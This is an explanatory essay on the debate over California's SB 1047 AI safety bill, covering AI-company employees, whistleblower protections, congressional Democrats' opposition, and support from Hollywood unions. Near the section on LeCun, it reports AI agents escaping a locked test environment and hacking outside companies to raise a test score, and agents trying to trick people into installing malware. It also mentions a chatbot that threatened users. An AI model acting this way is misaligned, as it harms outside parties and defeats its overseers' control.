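Newsom asked the group for a "science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks", according to a press release from Wiener. He had criticized SB 1047 for paying too little attention to how people used AI, but he was now asking the experts to study the models themselves.

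The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. It recommended that companies tell the public more about how they test their models and manage the risks. It also supported whistleblower protections, independent assessment of models and a system for reporting incidents. Several of these ideas had been in SB 1047, although the group relied much more on disclosure than on liability. It did not endorse any particular bill.

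Wiener used the report to argue for SB 53. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* also began its account of the new bill with SB 1047. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, part of the test that Li had called arbitrary, but applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This revenue test protected small companies more clearly than SB 1047's test based on the cost of a training run.

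Wiener said SB 53 would turn the voluntary safety commitments of companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into legal duties. Bengio had asked for the same thing in his reply to Li. He got a weaker version in SB 53, which left out the annual outside audits and the general duty of reasonable care he had supported in 2024.

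## What did employees of AI companies say?

On September 9, 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a statement asking Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta had criticized the bill, so some signers were publicly disagreeing with their own employers. Unlike most of the professors and investors in the debate, the signers had seen from the inside how these companies handled safety.

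### What the signers claimed

The signers wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Axios reported that they thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test models for these risks and adopt reasonable safeguards. They called the bill "a meaningful step forward", according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*.

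The employees had better grounds for their claim about testing than for their claim about risk. Their companies had already promised governments that they would run such tests, and the employees could see from the inside whether the tests were practical. Researchers at the University of California had objected that nobody could yet assess a model's dangerous capabilities scientifically, and the employees' experience was a partial answer. But "feasible" is a low standard, because a company can run a test and still miss the danger.

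The employees' claim about severe risks was a forecast without a date or a probability. They may see a new model months before the public does, which helps them judge what it can do but gives them no special knowledge of how terrorists obtain weapons.

### Who signed, and how many did not

The best-known signer was Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, who had already signed both of the professors' letters. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed, as did Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Two other former OpenAI employees who signed, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had been publicly criticizing the company for months. Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, probably risked less by signing, since Elon Musk, its owner, had endorsed the bill two weeks earlier.

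The San Francisco Standard found that 37 of the 113 signers still worked at companies opposing the bill, according to Tech.co. The table compares these 37 signers with rough estimates of each company's staff in 2024.

| Company | Current employees who signed | Approximate staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 19 | 2,600 | 0.7% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 1,700 | 0.9% |
| Meta (AI research division) | 3 | 1,200 | 0.3% |

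The percentages are rough, particularly for Meta, whose three signers may have worked outside the research division. The other 76 signers included people at Anthropic, former employees of several companies, and some who stayed anonymous, but Tech.co did not give a total for each group. Even if all 113 had been current employees, they would have made up less than 2 percent of the roughly 6,000 people at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's research division.

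The signers were also self-selected, so their views cannot be assumed to represent those of their colleagues. Employees who did not sign may have opposed the bill, had no opinion, never received the statement, or worried about their jobs. The 37 signatures from companies opposing the bill are the most informative, because those employees took a risk by signing. Anthropic employees risked less, since their company had already given the bill measured support.

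More people signed later. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted over 120 signatories by the time of the veto. For interviews, they offered reporters three former OpenAI employees, Cullen O'Keefe, Jeffrey Wu and Saunders, but no current employee of any AI company.

### Why the whistleblower clause mattered to them

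Whistleblower law mostly protected employees who reported that their employer had broken the law. It did little to help someone worried about a dangerous AI model, since hardly any laws applied to such models. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had complained about this gap in June in a general letter on AI risk, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

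OpenAI employees had another reason for concern. Vox had reported that departing staff would lose stock options that could be worth millions of dollars unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI said it had since removed these terms, but in July a group of former employees asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate its nondisclosure agreements.

The Assembly's privacy committee recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers in June, shortly after the letter came out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told The Markup that she had helped add it because people in the industry felt muzzled. The clause would have protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, even if their company had broken no law. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the clause in their long letters to legislators. It did not become law because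 Newsom vetoed the whole bill.

Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early version of an OpenAI model without the approval that OpenAI's safety rules required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

That is doubtful, because the model was GPT-4, which was too small to be a covered model, so the bill's main duties would not have applied. An employee would also have found it hard to argue that a limited trial of GPT-4 posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The incident does support Kokotajlo's broader point that companies under commercial pressure may ignore their own procedures.

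The clause also protected only people who went to government officials, so it would not have covered Kokotajlo's decision to tell his story to the *New York Times*. He and Saunders accepted this limit as a fair way to protect companies' intellectual property.

Saunders (2024) also raised his concerns in written testimony to the US Senate on September 17. He wrote that he had left OpenAI because he "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own about artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans. He wanted companies to share the results of their safety tests and supported an independent oversight organization.

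SB 53 brought back whistleblower protections. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would protect employees who report a "critical risk", or false statements about how a company manages one, to the authorities or to management. Companies would also have to set up an internal system for anonymous reports. The June letter had gone further and asked for anonymous reports to reach independent experts outside the company.

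### Kokotajlo and Saunders answer OpenAI

OpenAI came out against SB 1047 on August 21. The next day, two of its former employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), replied in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, telling Newsom and the leaders of the legislature that they were "disappointed but not surprised".

OpenAI had argued that the federal government was already working on AI safety. Saunders and Kokotajlo answered that none of the federal efforts OpenAI cited would protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that leaders in Congress had ruled out meaningful AI regulation, so waiting for a federal law could mean having no law.

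They responded to the warning that developers would leave California by pointing out that OpenAI had once suggested it might leave Europe over the EU's AI Act, but had stayed. The comparison was a little early, because the act had come into force only three weeks before and most of its duties did not yet apply. They also repeated Wiener's reply to the investors that moving away would not exempt a company from the bill.

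Like the professors, they pointed to voluntary promises, which OpenAI had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had repeatedly called for regulation, and they thought OpenAI's opposition to the bill cast doubt on how seriously it took its promises.

Their most useful evidence came from their time at the company. Besides describing the exit agreements and the trial in India, they wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns, and that a chatbot Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology had threatened users. They also quoted Leike, who complained when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

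Both men acknowledged that none of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. They said this was "only because truly dangerous systems have not yet been built", which their examples can't prove. But the examples were relevant to whether OpenAI deserved trust, and SB 1047 relied heavily on companies' own judgment. Someone who shared their low opinion of OpenAI had good reason to want outside auditors and protected whistleblowers as well.

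Their accusation that OpenAI's objections did not "seem in good faith" was weaker, because both men had left before the company announced its position and they gave no inside account of how it made the decision. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had engaged with the bill's text, although they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic requested.

### LeCun's "distorted view"

Meta's Yann LeCun criticized the employees on X two days after their statement. He wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, VentureBeat reported. He put this down to inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

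This has some merit. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to take a job at a company trying to build it, and they then work among colleagues who agree. The companies also encouraged such expectations. The Nation (2024) noted in August that, according to the top companies, human-level AI could be five years away.

However, LeCun gave a reason the employees might be wrong but did not show that they were. Inexperience does not explain Hinton's opinion. LeCun also worked for a company that opposed the bill, so he was no more independent than the people he was criticizing.

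LeCun and the employees disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, and neither side publicly made a prediction precise enough to test. LeCun doubted that the next big advances would come quickly, whereas the employees worried about particular abilities, such as hacking, which a model can be very good at long before it matches people at everything else.

Later events have supported the employees' warnings about hacking. In 2025 a press release from the California State Senate on SB 53 cited "concerning capability jumps" in the AI companies' own reports. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this on their own to score higher on a cybersecurity test.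 In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called such incidents "a warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They also mentioned agents that tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

The agents' attack came less than two years after the employees wrote "soon". It was far less serious than the attacks they had described, because the agents broke into technology companies rather than a power grid. It is also no evidence about biological weapons. LeCun could still be right that human-level AI is a long way off, and he has blamed the incidents of 2026 mainly on bad engineering. But a badly secured test can lead to a break-in only if the model being tested is good at hacking.

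### The employees' letter of 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, a much larger group of employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, all working at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total passed 1,200 the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). By August 2, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put it at 1,324.

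The signers were worried about AI systems speeding up the development of other AI systems. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

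The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the day it came out (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), which allows a comparison with 2024.

| | September 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers at launch | At least 113, current and former employees | 1,134, all current employees |
| From OpenAI | 15 current | 330 |
| From Google | 19 current (DeepMind) | 191 (all of Google) |
| From Meta | 3 current | 62 |
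| From Anthropic | No published total | 533 |
| Anonymous | Some | 267 |
| Request | Sign a state law with binding duties | Support work on tools for pacing AI development |

The number of current OpenAI employees who signed rose twenty-two-fold, and hiring probably explains only a small part of that. A bigger reason is that employees no longer had to defy their bosses to sign. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI also said in a statement, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world would at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help build the means to do so.

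The 2026 request was also much easier for a company to accept. It called for research and diplomacy, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed developers to audits and lawsuits. Leike and Olah signed both statements, and the later one was also signed by Dean Ball, an opponent of SB 1047 who by then worked at OpenAI.

Employees were far less willing to sign a stronger statement. Only six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, none of them in leadership, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The increase to more than a thousand signers nine months later therefore reflects the milder request and the executives' support as well as growing concern about AI.

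Employees still challenged their companies when they felt strongly enough. After the Pentagon penalized Anthropic for refusing to allow its AI to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the work Anthropic had turned down.

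## Why did Nancy Pelosi and other congressional Democrats oppose a state bill?

Members of Congress have no vote on state bills and rarely take public positions on them. But in August 2024, nine of California's roughly 40 House Democrats publicly opposed SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose organized the opposition, and Nancy Pelosi was its most famous member. They argued that there was little evidence for the dangers the bill addressed, that nobody yet had reliable tests for them, that the bill would lead developers to stop releasing open models, and that Congress should write the rules.

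Some supporters of the bill suspected other motives. Technology companies and their employees had given large sums to several of the members, and Wiener later won Pelosi's seat in Congress.

### Lofgren's letter to Wiener

Lofgren was the top Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which handles AI legislation. On August 7 she sent Wiener a three-page letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) posted online. She wrote that she rarely contacted the California legislature about its bills and had not expected this one to "move quickly".

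Lofgren's first objection was that the science of AI safety was too young to support a law. SB 1047 relied partly on guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, and she said this guidance did not exist yet. Without standard tests, a developer could not say with confidence whether a model might cause a "critical harm".

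Lofgren also saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties. On open models, she cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. After seeking public comments, the agency had concluded that the government should monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. This was her strongest evidence, because the agency had studied the issue and had no stake in the fight over SB 1047. But its advice was about the models that existed then, and SB 1047 would have covered none of them.

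Lofgren supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and she accepted that the risks of some open models might justify precautions. But she asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

Wiener answered on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns, and that he found it "somewhat puzzling" that she thought the bill was moving quickly. He had published an outline eleven months earlier, and the bill had since passed five committees and the full Senate.

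Wiener also corrected Lofgren on the shutdown requirement. She had warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model if its developer could "pull the plug at any time". He replied, as he had to the venture firms in July, that the requirement did not cover copies beyond the developer's control. The developer of a closed model can already cut customers off, so the requirement would have changed little for businesses that depend on such a model.

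On the question of evidence, Wiener distinguished catastrophe from extinction. He wrote that SB 1047 was about new pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks, not "Terminator". He quoted an expert who had tested one model's knowledge of biological weapons and said such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". One tester's impression is weak evidence, but a trend in what models can do is relevant to a law about future models, and the kind of proof Lofgren wanted might not exist until the first disaster.

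Wiener responded to her complaint that the bill neglected present harms by listing nine other bills, and added that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 opposed those too.

Wiener and Lofgren disagreed most seriously about the tests. Wiener admitted that NIST had not finished its guidance, but it had published a detailed draft in July, and he thought that waiting for complete clarity would mean never passing a law. He also pointed out that the largest developers had already promised the White House to run such tests. This was awkward for Lofgren, because if the tests were too immature for a law, the companies' promises to run them could not have been very reassuring. But a company that runs the tests voluntarily and misses a danger faces no penalty under its promise, whereas under SB 1047 a court might have had to decide after a disaster whether the company had tested carefully enough,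 with no agreed standard to go by.

### Eight members ask for a veto

The business group CalChamber publicized Lofgren's letter opposing the bill on August 9, two days after she wrote it. Ro Khanna, who represented Santa Clara and other parts of Silicon Valley, issued a statement on August 13, according to a footnote in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047*. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted him as agreeing "wholeheartedly that there is a need for legislation" but worrying that SB 1047 "as currently written would be ineffective". Khanna said he wanted to protect workers and address misinformation, deepfakes and growing wealth inequality.

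On August 15, Lofgren, Khanna and six other California Democrats wrote to Newsom, asking him to veto the bill. The others were Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to give their views on state legislation, as Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported.

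The eight also asked for a veto unusually early. The full Assembly had not yet voted, and major amendments to the text they were criticizing were promised that same day. But the Senate had already passed the bill almost unanimously, and the eight probably saw Newsom as their best chance of stopping it.

Most of the letter repeated Lofgren's arguments. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quoted the members' claim that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They said the bill was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and would create unnecessary risks for California's economy "with very little public safety benefit".

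They made one newer point, that a developer could not certify what would happen with its product without undermining its users' privacy rights. A company trying to prevent every misuse might indeed have to read its customers' conversations, but SB 1047 never required certainty. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, such misreadings probably helped persuade the legislature to drop the phrase "reasonable assurance" in August.

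The following week, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, published a reply titled *Setting the Record Straight*. In it, he asked all the members to withdraw their opposition if the Assembly passed the bill. The members had claimed that developers would have to follow NIST guidance and that no such guidance existed. Gandhi said both claims were wrong. He overstated the second point, because the July document he relied on was only a draft, as Wiener had acknowledged. He also defended the bill using its "reasonable care" standard, which was introduced by an amendment after the members wrote their letter.

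### Pelosi's statement

Pelosi issued her statement on August 16. According to The American Prospect, this appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat. The Irish technology news site Silicon Republic also covered the statement in *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

In the best-known line of her statement, Pelosi said many members of Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* reproduces much of the text. Pelosi began with President Biden's and Congress's work on AI, and mentioned a bipartisan House task force led by two Californians, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte. She said Congress was still considering "if and what standards and guardrails" to put into law.

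Pelosi relied heavily on other people's judgment. She cited Lofgren's letter and the letter by the eight members, and told readers who wanted "a better path" to consult Fei-Fei Li, whose Fortune article had appeared ten days earlier. This was sensible for a politician with no technical training, but it meant her statement added little to the case against the bill. Her reputation still helped the opponents a lot, because few California Democrats in 2024 would have wanted to defy her. She had represented San Francisco since 1987 and led her party in the House for twenty years.

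KQED reported that Pelosi kept objecting as the bill went to Newsom at the end of August. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also published an open letter against it by August 29. Like Pelosi, Breed had no vote on the bill, but she was a longtime ally of Wiener, and OpenAI and Anthropic were based in her city. Their opposition put Wiener at odds with the two most prominent Democrats in his own city.

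### After the amendments

Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on August 19, this time to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly. In their letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published, they said the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible. They particularly liked a new requirement for developers to report publicly on their models, and they repeated their support for CalCompute and whistleblower protections. But they still wanted the legislature to reject the bill.

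They no longer mentioned a kill switch and concentrated on open models. To prevent chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, they proposed federal rules on the physical tools needed to make the weapons instead. A terrorist who learns from a chatbot how to make a virus still needs equipment and materials, and controls on those work no matter where the information came from. But they would not stop a cyberattack, because the attacker may need only a computer. A state law on developers also would not prevent Congress from regulating laboratory supplies, so the legislature did not have to choose between the two approaches.

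Lofgren and Eshoo also doubted that California could keep dangerous open models out, writing that people in the state could download a model released in another state. This is true, but Wiener meant the bill to cover out-of-state developers that did business in California. Their argument is also hard to reconcile with their fear that the bill would ruin open-source development. A law too weak to stop anyone from getting open models would do little damage to the people who use them. The two claims are consistent only if developers in California stopped releasing models while developers elsewhere continued.

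Unlike most opponents, who feared that the bill would cover too many firms, Lofgren and Eshoo worried that it would cover too few, because a handful of giants might then influence the regulators to protect their own power. They suggested finding ways for small firms to "safely comply with the same requirements" as large ones. Their concern was thoughtful, but following their suggestion could have made the bill much more demanding for start-ups.

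### Should California have waited for Congress?

Californians in Congress usually defended their state's right to make its own rules. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that they had fought to protect California's privacy and clean-air laws from federal interference, even against intense opposition. They thought AI was different because the United States had to stay ahead of China and negotiate with other countries, and only the federal government could do that. They concluded that SB 1047 would be "adverse to the national interest" and that the state should defer to Congress.

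They were right that a national law would apply everywhere and spare companies from following different rules in different states, but it was not clear that Congress would pass one. Lofgren and Eshoo cited their own record, including fifteen committee hearings since 2019 and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. That work had produced research programs and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Wiener had already told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had not passed a major technology law "since computers used floppy disks".

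Gandhi gave a better reason not to wait. Congress can override state laws, so passing SB 1047 would not have prevented a federal law later. California would lose little by going first if Congress later acted, and would have some protection if it didn't. Opponents could answer that companies would have to spend money complying in the meantime, and that some of the damage to open models might be hard to undo.

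Pelosi had not always preferred federal technology rules. In 2017, federal regulators in the first Trump administration voted to repeal net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favoring some websites over others. The next year, Pelosi appeared with Wiener in San Francisco to support his state bill restoring net neutrality. She asked the audience to "applaud Senator Scott Wiener for his great leadership" (Office of Nancy Pelosi, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, 2018).

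Pelosi defended state laws again in November 2025, during Donald Trump's second term, when Republicans were trying to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. She, Khanna and Bera joined Representative Doris Matsui and dozens of other Democrats in a letter to the leaders of Congress opposing the plan. In the letter (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025), they called SB 53, the narrower law Wiener wrote after the veto, "a common-sense framework" and said the federal government had yet to enact "or even seriously discuss" a comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability.

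This is hard to reconcile with Pelosi's August 2024 statement, which cited the work of Congress as a reason to oppose SB 1047. Ted Lieu, whose task force she mentioned in that statement, signed the 2025 letter too. Pelosi may simply have liked SB 53 better, since it required much less of developers and several of them had welcomed it. But her record also suggests that she wanted states to act when Republicans ran the federal government, and trusted federal rules more when Biden was president. Many politicians in both parties similarly change their view of state regulation depending on who holds power in Washington.

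Lofgren, Peters, Barragán and Correa did not sign the 2025 letter, but this does not show that they wanted to block state laws, since people may not sign a letter for many reasons. Eshoo and Cárdenas had left Congress by then.

### Judgment, local industry, money or rivalry?

There is good evidence that Lofgren meant what she wrote. She was the ranking member of the House Science Committee, which worked on AI, and scientists and engineers on its Democratic staff wrote her a memo on the amendments. She praised parts of the bill and acknowledged improvements, which someone looking for any excuse to kill it might not have done. She gave the same reasons as before on the day of the veto, saying in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and that the federal government should make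 them.

Lofgren's mistake about the kill switch counts against her, because she wrote that she had "carefully reviewed" the bill but repeated a popular criticism that its author had already answered. This looks more like carelessness than dishonesty, and Li had made the same mistake in Fortune the day before. Lofgren cited a different set of studies and reports in her two letters and did not cite Li, so Li's influence is clear only in Pelosi's case.

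The American Prospect and Gandhi both complained that the members had echoed industry talking points. The arguments were similar, but the similarity could also have an innocent explanation. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that their staff constantly talked to academics, civil society groups, open-source developers, venture capitalists and companies of all sizes. Such an office will hear most often from those with the time and money to keep calling, and companies have more of both than most academics do.

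Local industry is a simpler explanation for the members from Silicon Valley. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented many people who worked for, started or invested in technology companies, and would have had reason to worry about their districts' main employers even without donations. This explains less about the other signers, whose districts were in or around San Diego, Sacramento, Los Angeles and Orange County. They may have deferred to colleagues who knew the subject better, or cared about the state's economy as a whole.

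In The American Prospect, Garrison Lovely tried to measure the role of money. He used data from OpenSecrets, which tracks political donations, to examine the 20 largest contributors to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna over their careers.

| Source of contributions to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading AI companies and AI investors | More than $2.7 million |
| Other software companies in industry groups that opposed the bill | $1.5 million |
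| Total | $4.2 million |

Google was by far the largest source, at nearly $1 million. The total came to almost half of what the three had received from their top 20 contributors. Lovely also reported that Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team, and that Lofgren had long opposed laws regulating Big Tech.

These figures show that the three had strong financial ties to the industry, but they cannot show why the three opposed the bill, for several reasons:

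- They cover whole careers. Lofgren and Eshoo had been in Congress for about thirty years, and most of that time came before anyone had thought of SB 1047.
- They include donations from employees. A Google engineer in San Jose who gives money to her own representative counts toward Google's total, even if she supports the bill.
- They leave out everyone else. Lovely did not analyze the other five signers, or the California Democrats who stayed silent. If members who stayed silent had received just as much from technology companies, the money would explain very little.
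- They do not show which came first. Companies often give to politicians who already agree with them.

Pelosi also had a large financial interest in technology companies. The American Prospect reported that, according to her 2023 disclosure, her household owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her husband bought about $2.4 million more of Nvidia stock in June and July 2024. But her financial interest in SB 1047 was small, because the bill was unlikely to move these companies' share prices much. Audits and safety protocols would have cost companies of that size a tiny fraction of their revenue.

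Pelosi's other reasons were enough to explain her opposition, though rivalry with Wiener might have made it easier for her to criticize him. Wiener later ran for her seat, but reading her statement as an attempt to weaken a possible successor relies mostly on hindsight. She spoke a day after eight colleagues had made the same case, and none of them held a seat that a San Francisco state senator could run for. She had also praised Wiener warmly in 2018, when his rise could have worried her just as much.

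A mixture of judgment and local interest best fits the evidence on why these members opposed SB 1047. They worked on federal technology policy, talked to technology companies constantly, and had come to see the industry's success as part of their job. They could therefore be skeptical of such a law without having been bribed or holding a grudge.

### What they did next

After the veto, MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes a letter from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asking Pelosi and the other members to pass federal protections for AI whistleblowers. This was an obvious first step because the members had said in August that they liked this part of SB 1047, and they wanted federal rules.

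Khanna's position changed the most. On September 28, 2026, he announced what he called the most comprehensive AI legislation to date, according to Common Dreams. His bill would ban AI that improves itself without human input, at least until the federal government had proper safeguards. It would create a federal agency for AI safety and place independent auditors inside every frontier lab. Developers who disabled kill switches or other safeguards could face criminal penalties.

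This is far stricter than SB 1047, which called for one outside audit a year and did not restrict self-improving AI. Khanna also told CNBC that there was "actually a civilizational extinction risk", two years after signing a letter that criticized SB 1047 for dwelling on hypothetical existential risks. He had good reason to reconsider, because AI agents had broken into outside companies that summer and many of the industry's employees were asking for ways to slow development. He still wanted a federal law, but Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said the same week that he hoped any safeguards would be voluntary, so the bill had little chance of passing soon.

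In September 2026, Wiener claimed in an interview with Mission Local that his side had been right about the bill and its critics had been mistaken. In February, he had said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He will be able to propose that standard himself in Congress, where he will succeed Pelosi. He won the election in November, and his opponent conceded the next day, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

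## Why did Hollywood performers and labor unions back the bill?

In September 2024, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, more than 125 people from film, television and music, several other unions and two women's groups asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, although the bill would not have protected anyone's likeness, voice or job. Many of them had already seen AI or social media hurt people they represented, and they did not trust the industry to police more powerful systems by itself.

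SAG-AFTRA's lobbyist wrote to Newsom on the union's behalf on September 9, and individual artists published an open letter supporting the bill on September 24. The union's president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, and 12 members of its national board also signed the artists' letter.

### The strike and the replica bills

SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, and its actors went on strike for 118 days in 2023. AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement, according to *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024). Actors feared losing work to digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Under the deal that ended the strike, studios must get a performer's informed consent before creating a replica and pay for using it. CBS News reported that Crabtree-Ireland said 99 percent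 of members would probably have ratified the contract if AI had not been an issue.

A union contract binds only the employers who sign it, so SAG-AFTRA also wanted laws. AB 2602 requires performers' informed consent to the use of a digital replica in place of their work, and AB 1836 requires the estate's consent to replicate a dead performer. Crabtree-Ireland called AB 2602 "one of our top legislative priorities" in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024), and noted that it also covered performers outside the union. Newsom signed both bills at SAG-AFTRA headquarters on September 17. Drescher told Fortune (2024) that they expanded on the protections "we fought so hard for last year".

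The union gave SB 1047 much less attention. Variety reported that SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while the bill was in the legislature, and that the other Hollywood unions never joined it. The Writers Guild had also gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI, so a dispute with studios over the technology did not automatically lead a union to support the bill.

### The union's reasons

Shane Gusman, SAG-AFTRA's lobbyist in Sacramento, began his letter by describing how people had already used AI to make fake pornographic images of the union's members and to steal their likenesses. He called SB 1047 "a measured first step" toward protecting members and the public. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that this made the union sound willing to back almost any law against AI, however distant from its own concerns.

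Alexander had a point, since SB 1047 would have done nothing about fake pornography, but he left out part of the letter. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) reported that Gusman also described the bill's main purpose and mentioned biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, so the union evidently knew what kind of bill it was endorsing.

Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, told Variety that members had "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI" and that SB 1047 seemed to be the only bill aimed solely at systems powerful enough to cause a mass disaster. His comparison of the two dangers has some force, because fake pornography usually comes from strangers misusing a tool, and SB 1047 was largely about what strangers might do with a much more capable one. Actors who have suffered from deepfakes have good reason to want oversight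 of AI companies, but the experience gives them no special knowledge of how likely a catastrophe is.

### The artists' letter

The artists thanked Newsom for signing the replica bills, then told him that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". They wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction, and complained that the bill's "billionaire opponents" dismissed those threats as fantastical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). Lovely called this the first organized celebrity effort for AI rules that went beyond the entertainment industry's own interests.

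The signers cited the letter that employees of AI companies had published two weeks earlier, and did not claim to be experts themselves. Deadline quoted them as writing that SB 1047 would bring in the safeguards "these industry insiders are asking for". Pelosi had similarly relied on Fei-Fei Li when she opposed the bill. Someone who already trusted the employees would have learned little about AI from the artists, but the artists could bring the employees' warning to people who had never heard of it.

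They also appealed to Newsom as past supporters and allies. J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, Jane Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside him, and Mark Ruffalo had supported him against the 2021 recall. "We voted for you," they wrote, and said they wanted to keep believing he would stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants".

Opponents had fewer famous performers to call on. Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto, but the song was unlikely to persuade songwriters who were worried about AI, such as Diane Warren.

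### Voice actors and women's groups

NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote to Newsom on September 19, asking him to sign SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill that makes developers disclose information about the data they use to train AI. They presented the two bills as a package that would make companies more open and accountable, and did not describe any particular catastrophe. Their main example of harm was a fake campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, a natural choice for voice actors.

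The National Organization for Women (NOW), a feminist group with about 500,000 members, argued that the dangers AI experts had warned of would fall disproportionately on vulnerable people, including women. This unequal harm is easier to see with deepfakes, which NOW had already campaigned against, than with a cyberattack on a power grid. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge she also got involved because she saw the bill as part of a larger effort to hold Big Tech accountable.

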